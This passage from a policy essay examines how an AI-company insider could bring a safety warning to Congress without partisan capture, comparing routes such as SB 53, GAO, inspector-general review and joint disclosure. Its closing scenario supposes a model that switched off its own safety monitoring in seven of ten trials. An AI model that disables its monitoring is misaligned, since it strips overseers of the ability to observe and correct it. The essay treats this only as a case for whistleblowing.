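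Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a related case for building on popular anger about jobs and fairness. It quotes Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First, who says that people worrying about these things "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet". Leicht argues in *The Flood* that the child-safety groups, unions and populists in such a coalition would never accept a deal that gave up state laws in return for narrow safety rules, and that their opposition may have scared cosponsors away from Trahan and Obernolte's bill.

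The experiments don't support the strongest form of Lovely's claim. The carbon tax in Van Boven and colleagues' study was mildly popular, averaging 0.89 on a scale from −3 to +3, but a Democratic label still reduced Republican support for it. Lovely's examples also include only cases where partisan pressure worked or did no harm, and leave out cases where it hardened the other side's opposition, such as climate change.

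His better argument is that the public must already care about the issue. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* tested how far people follow Trump's position on issues that matter to them personally. Republicans who cared about an issue were less likely to follow Trump when he took a liberal position on it, but more likely to follow him when he took a conservative one. So public concern protects a cause from a party leader only while the leader's position looks out of place for the party. If opposing AI regulation comes to seem the natural Republican view, raising the issue's profile could make Republican voters follow Trump more closely.

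A party label is also unlikely to destroy support for the cause. In Van Boven and colleagues' experiment, a Democratic label moved Republicans from mild support to near indifference. In 2016, after decades of partisan argument, 63% of Republicans still believed in climate change, down from 70% two years earlier. In Tappin and colleagues' experiment, arguments were no less persuasive when party leaders opposed them. The most likely harms are the loss of a few Republican votes in Congress, which can be enough to kill a bill, and lower voter trust in the people who gave the warning.

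Lovely's critics also tend to treat a party label as the only danger. The triggers that Jacobson and colleagues identified include the choice of policy tools and of committee, so the parties could divide over AI even if every safety group stayed neutral. Refusing a partisan champion might then reduce publicity for the cause without keeping it bipartisan.

Campaigners and insiders have different things at stake. Lovely wants enough pressure to change Trump's mind, which hardly depends on whether Republican voters believe that a particular model failed a particular test. An insider is also harder to replace than an unpopular campaign spokesman, because the account depends on the insider's honesty. Zhang's results suggest that a partisan association does the most damage to trust in the messenger.

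## Ways to carry a warning to Congress with less partisan risk

An insider can decide who gets the warning, in what order and in what form, but can't control how voters react to a senator's name. Each choice has drawbacks. The recipients who act fastest tend to use a warning to help their party, and those with the best technical staff usually can't make a company answer.

The table compares eight routes for a technical claim, such as a failed safety test, that an insider can support with documents. The ratings are rough judgements, and a very good aide or a neglected agency could change any of them.

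| Route | Speed | Publicity | Power to compel answers | Technical checking | Exposure to partisan use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | Days | High if the member wants it | None, unless the member is a chair | Weak | High |
| Chair and ranking member together | Weeks | Low at first, high if they agree | The chair's subpoena | Fair, as each side can consult its own experts | Moderate |
| Full committee | Months | High | Subpoena, backed by contempt | Fair | Moderate to high, as the majority runs it |
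| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Often a year | A public report | Strong over agencies, weak over companies | Good | Low |
| Federal agency | Weeks to years | Usually low | Subpoenas and penalties, within the agency's own law | Varies widely | Moderate, as the president picks its leaders |
| California's offices under SB 53 | No deadline for acting | Low | The Attorney General can sue over violations | Still developing | Moderate |
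| Outside evaluator | Weeks | Depends on its contract | None | Best, if it can test the model | Low |
| Press | Days to weeks | Highest | None | Varies | Moderate |

GAO investigates for Congress. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and it treats requests from committee chairs and ranking members equally. It gives requests from other members the lowest priority, so an insider would need a committee leader to make the request. GAO could examine whether the Commerce Department had tested a model properly, but it probably couldn't make OpenAI hand over a log. S. 1792 doesn't name GAO as a protected recipient, but it would protect people who assist "any investigation of Congress", which might cover a GAO study.

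Federal agencies can compel answers only about the subjects Congress has given them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A lawyer may therefore have to recast the warning to fit an agency's powers. The Securities and Exchange Commission might take an interest, for example, if a company told investors it had tested a model thoroughly when it hadn't.

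The White House has its own channel, but it depends on companies. In autumn 2026 the White House set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026), but the accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). An auditor with good access could check a technical warning better than any congressional aide, but the company will choose and pay the auditor.

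### Whom an insider can tell under SB 53

California's SB 53 handles reports from companies and employees separately. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Companies and members of the public can report incidents through the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

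The labour code published by FindLaw protects employees who take warnings to the Attorney General, "a federal authority" or certain people inside the company. But when the danger is catastrophic and breaks no law, it protects only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents. Contractors and outside evaluators do not have this protection.

It is unclear whether a senator is a "federal authority" under SB 53. LawAI thinks the phrase may exclude members of Congress, and Luskin (2025) raises the same doubt in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud, expressly protects disclosures to members and committees of Congress. An insider who relies on SB 53 when writing to a senator may have to wait for a court to decide whether the law applied.

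An insider might be able to solve this problem by sending the report to California's Attorney General, which is a legally protected disclosure, and asking the office to forward it to a congressional committee. *CA SB53* lets the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services pass employees' reports to the federal government. Neither office has to agree, and both must weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before forwarding a report.

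California's older whistleblower law covers more employees. It protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to a government agency or gives information to a public body conducting an inquiry. A congressional committee with an open investigation seems to fit that description better than a senator's personal office. SB 53 requires large AI companies to follow their own published safety frameworks, so skipping a promised test may be a breach that any employee can report.

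Reporting to these offices is private but may not achieve much. Employees' reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and from 2027 the Attorney General will publish only anonymised annual summaries of them, so the public may never find out if the state ignores a warning. LawAI says that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law. Both offices need more technical expertise, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) likewise concludes that California must strengthen its capacity to assess AI.

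The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's reporting rules, but only up to $10,000 for retaliating against an employee. The employee's own lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can also block the retaliation while the case continues.

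### The 1998 Act and its filter

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets employees and contractors of intelligence agencies report an "urgent concern" to their agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog who tests the complaint before any politician sees it. The term covers serious abuses and false statements to Congress, but not differences of opinion about policy.

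DeVine (2024) sets out the timetable in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible and, if so, to send it to the head of the agency. The head then has seven days to send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments. If the inspector general doesn't forward the complaint, or describes it inaccurately, the complainant may go to the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and follow the head's instructions on protecting classified material.

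This design helps with a technical warning because someone with access to the records examines the complaint before members receive it, and both parties receive it together. But a few officials can hold up a complaint, as happened with the Ukraine complaint in 2019.

The officer filed that complaint on 12 August. The inspector general found it credible and urgent, and forwarded it on 26 August to the acting Director of National Intelligence, who should have sent it to the committees by 2 September. Instead, the director's office consulted the Justice Department, which concluded that a president's phone call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. The argument relied on the wording of one law. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019) notes that this law, unlike the others defining an urgent concern, referred specifically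 to the director's authority.

The committees got the complaint on 25 September, about three weeks late. By then the press had reported that the administration was withholding it, and the House Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, had announced an impeachment inquiry the day before, so most members had taken a position before they could read it. The inspector general's review still had one lasting benefit, because anyone who called the officer a partisan had to explain why a Trump appointee had found the complaint credible.

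Congress later closed the gaps. A law for 2022 gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what is urgent, and another for 2023 removed the reference to the director's authority. But these changes made the outcome depend more on who the inspector general is. In May 2025 someone filed a complaint alleging that the director, Tulsi Gabbard, had restricted classified information for political reasons. Congressional leaders did not see it until 2 February 2026. Gabbard's office said the classified details required a long legal and security review. The inspector general who first handled the complaint treated it as urgent, although she did not find its main claim credible. Her successor wrote that he would have called it non-urgent, in which case lawmakers would never have received it, as Newsday reported.

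The direct route to the committees also failed. According to *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, Gabbard still had not given the complainant the required security guidance on 24 February. She was both the subject of the complaint and the official whose instructions the complainant needed to talk to Congress.

AI companies have no inspector general, so an AI insider would need a substitute, such as an independent evaluator or an expert whom both parties trust. Given what happened in 2019 and 2025, this person should be able to add an opinion to the warning but not stop its delivery. If the review isn't finished after, say, 14 days, the file should go to both parties with a note saying so.

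### How a joint disclosure works

In a joint disclosure, the insider's lawyer gives the same file to a committee's chair and ranking member on terms agreed beforehand. Congress has no standard procedure for this, so the lawyer has to write one. The terms need to cover six things.

**Identical documents.** The lawyer numbers every page and sends both staffs the same electronic file within minutes of each other, along with its hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. Sending the file to both staffs at nearly the same time prevents a dispute like the one over Reuveni's records, which reached Democrats days before they reached Grassley. The page numbers and hash make a shortened copy easy to detect. Both staffs should also interview the insider together, with equal time and one transcript, so that neither has an interview the other hasn't seen.

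**A written technical summary** can state in two pages what the company tested, how many tests it ran, how many the model failed and who chose the ones in the file. It should also state what the evidence doesn't show. If the model failed seven tests out of ten, for example, the summary might say that the file doesn't show how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use, or whether the company has since fixed the fault. These caveats make it harder for a member to exaggerate, and they protect the insider if the company later produces a test that the model passed. The drawback is that opponents will quote the caveats, but the company's lawyers would have found the same gaps.

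The lawyer prepares **an index** that lists every document by number, date and type, including any held back and the reason. A reporter who sees only pages 14 to 16 can then ask for the rest. In the earlier example of ten tests, a reader who saw only the three failures would have known from the index that there were seven other results. The descriptions must not identify the source, so "internal test report, October" is better than the name of the engineer who wrote it.

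**Agreed redactions.** The lawyer proposes redactions and labels each with its purpose, such as protecting the source or a bystander, or hiding a security weakness. Staff from both parties check the redactions against the full text in the lawyer's office and have a few days to object. Someone both parties accept, perhaps a retired judge, settles disagreements. This keeps dangerous details out of the press and prevents suspicion that the redactions hide whatever one party found inconvenient.

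**A lawyer as custodian.** The insider's lawyer keeps the reference copy, records who received what and when, and answers questions so that the insider doesn't have to. Fewer aides then learn the insider's name, and the file survives when staff leave or a committee changes hands. But giving a company document to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged, so the company can still go to court to get it. The lawyer should come from a group that has defended sources Democrats disliked and sources Republicans disliked, as the Government Accountability Project has.

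If either office publishes any part early, a fallback term lets the lawyer and the other office release the summary, the index and the redacted file the same day. This removes most of the advantage of leaking first, which both parties tried to gain during the Benghazi inquiry. The insider needs this protection because a court is unlikely to enforce an office's promise. An office that wants everything public could trigger the fallback on purpose, so the redacted file has to be safe to publish from the first day.

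None of this makes the parties agree. When congressional leaders of both parties saw the complaint against Gabbard, they still divided along party lines, according to *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard* (Klepper, 2026). Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, agreed with the finding that the complaint wasn't credible and thought it was politically motivated. Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, thought Gabbard's office had tried to bury it. Neither could check much, because they had read a heavily redacted copy and her office had refused to show them the intelligence report behind it. A full file with a technical summary ought to do better, though a complaint about a cabinet member is more likely to divide the parties than one about a company.

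### Objections to the quieter routes

Joint disclosure is slower than a call to one senator, and either side can stall. A chair friendly with the company could keep asking for more time until the model is on sale. The terms should therefore require both sides to agree on redactions but not on whether to act, and set a date after which either office may proceed alone. Ten working days might be reasonable for a short file. However, staff who honestly need longer to understand a test may see the deadline as an ultimatum and refuse to take part.

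Sending a warning to an agency instead of a politician doesn't necessarily take it out of politics. The director who delayed the Ukraine complaint worked for the president accused in it, and under Biden, Republicans argued that the Justice Department had protected the president's son. According to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the Super Intelligence Force, so it also answers to the president. If administration officials have approved the model, the administration also has a stake in how the warning is judged. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a Democratic bill requiring government approval of advanced models before release would formalise what the Trump administration already does in effect.

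California has the same problem with the parties reversed. Its Attorney General is an elected Democrat, and a Republican in Congress could easily dismiss a warning from his office. Agencies and state offices are still useful because their investigators, unlike senators, have to build a case that would stand up in court. An insider who reports to both a federal agency and California makes it harder for either one to suppress the warning.

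Sometimes only members of the minority party will listen. After OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers, every signatory of the letter to the company was a House Democrat. An insider in that position has no reason to stay silent for the sake of balance. But offering the same file to the other party usually takes little effort, and a record of any refusal is useful. A Democrat who can show that the Republican chair received the same pages on the same day is much harder to accuse of hiding something. A hostile office may tip off the company, so the lawyer should first offer only the summary, with nothing in it that could identify the source.

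If a chair refuses, the insider can look for one interested member from each party. Hashim and colleagues report that Republican Celeste Maloy has joined Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs on a draft bill to place government evaluators inside AI companies. These three members couldn't issue a subpoena, and they would have a stake in the warning because a failed test would help their bill, but a letter from them would at least be bipartisan.

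Insiders who want political action may see a neutral procedure as a way of avoiding it. A researcher who believes that companies should stop building superintelligence has good reason to go to Sanders. If the warning is a personal forecast, like Coxon's, joint disclosure adds little because the two staffs have few documents to compare. An insider with a test result can give the evidence to both parties and then campaign openly for a policy, though not for a candidate, given the trust *Nature* lost by endorsing Biden. Still, an insider who waits for a neutral process to finish may miss the week when a campaign could have succeeded.

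### An insider in December 2026

Suppose a safety tester at a large AI company in California concludes on 7 December 2026 that managers are ignoring a serious failure. In seven of ten trials, the company's newest model switched off the software monitoring it. The tester has the results, and the company doesn't know that anyone plans to report them.

The company probably doesn't have to report the failure, because SB 53 counts a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it. In a report, the tester would therefore have to argue that the model poses a catastrophic risk, or that the company broke its own safety framework by carrying on. A lawyer should decide which argument fits before the tester contacts anyone.

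Control of Congress changes in less than four weeks. Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats, according to Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, so from January they will have the votes to approve subpoenas without Republican help. But a new House committee can't act until it has chosen its members and adopted rules, which often takes until late January or February. In the Senate, the old chairs usually stay in place until the parties agree on a resolution to reorganise the committees. A Senate subpoena issued in December is more likely than a House one to survive the change, because the Senate treats itself as a continuing body.

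A committee's ranking member in December will usually be its chair in January, so a tester who makes a joint disclosure to the chair and ranking member reaches both the current chair and the likely next one. On the Senate Commerce Committee these are Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell, whom Hashim and Irwin expected to become chair if Democrats won. Cantwell has published a plan for "constant oversight" of the most advanced models by government and independent experts, so she might use the test to argue for it. Cruz has been negotiating his own bill.

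Republican chairs may be willing to listen, too. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue". Committees can evidently still work in December when both parties want answers. In House and Senate hearings in the first week of that month, members of both parties harshly questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether the company's chips had reached China. Hashim and colleagues thought subpoenas for Nvidia's board were likely.

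| Time before the danger becomes real | The current chair is willing to act | Only the incoming chair is willing |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Report to California's Attorney General, then give the file to both leaders the same day and ask for a joint public letter | Report to California's Attorney General and a federal agency, give the file to both leaders, and let the incoming chair speak within 48 hours |
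| Several weeks | Full joint disclosure, with interviews in December and a Senate subpoena if the company refuses to answer | Full joint disclosure, a letter now asking the company to preserve its records, and a subpoena once the new committee is ready |
| No fixed deadline | Full joint disclosure and a joint request to GAO | Give both staffs the file in December and let the new committee start in February |

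If the company plans to release the model on 14 December, the tester cannot wait for agreed redactions. The tester should report to California's Attorney General first because that report has the clearest legal protection, but the Attorney General may not act within a week. A public letter from members of Congress might be the only thing that makes the company hesitate, in which case the tester would have to accept some partisan risk. Even a rushed disclosure should mention the seven failures in ten and go to both leaders, which takes only a few more minutes.

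With a release planned for February, the tester has time for the full procedure. The letter asking the company to preserve its records is the most urgent part, because the company might routinely delete logs before any new committee can demand them. The tester should also avoid saving the file for a Democratic chair. Republicans could fairly ask why nobody had shown them the evidence while they still had the power to act on it, and they would probably describe a January disclosure as the start of the congressional investigations predicted for both chambers in NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). The same advice would apply with the parties reversed if Republicans were about to take over from Democrats.

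If the problem is a weak testing programme and no release is near, the tester can use the company's internal channel first. SB 53 requires large developers to let these employees report anonymously, to update them every month and to share the reports with directors every quarter. LawAI warns that a company can often work out who wrote such a report, so the tester should talk to a lawyer and settle the joint terms before using the channel. The outside auditor that the company is due to hire by 31 December might also find the fault independently. A committee could then ask about the auditor's findings without revealing that an insider had come forward.
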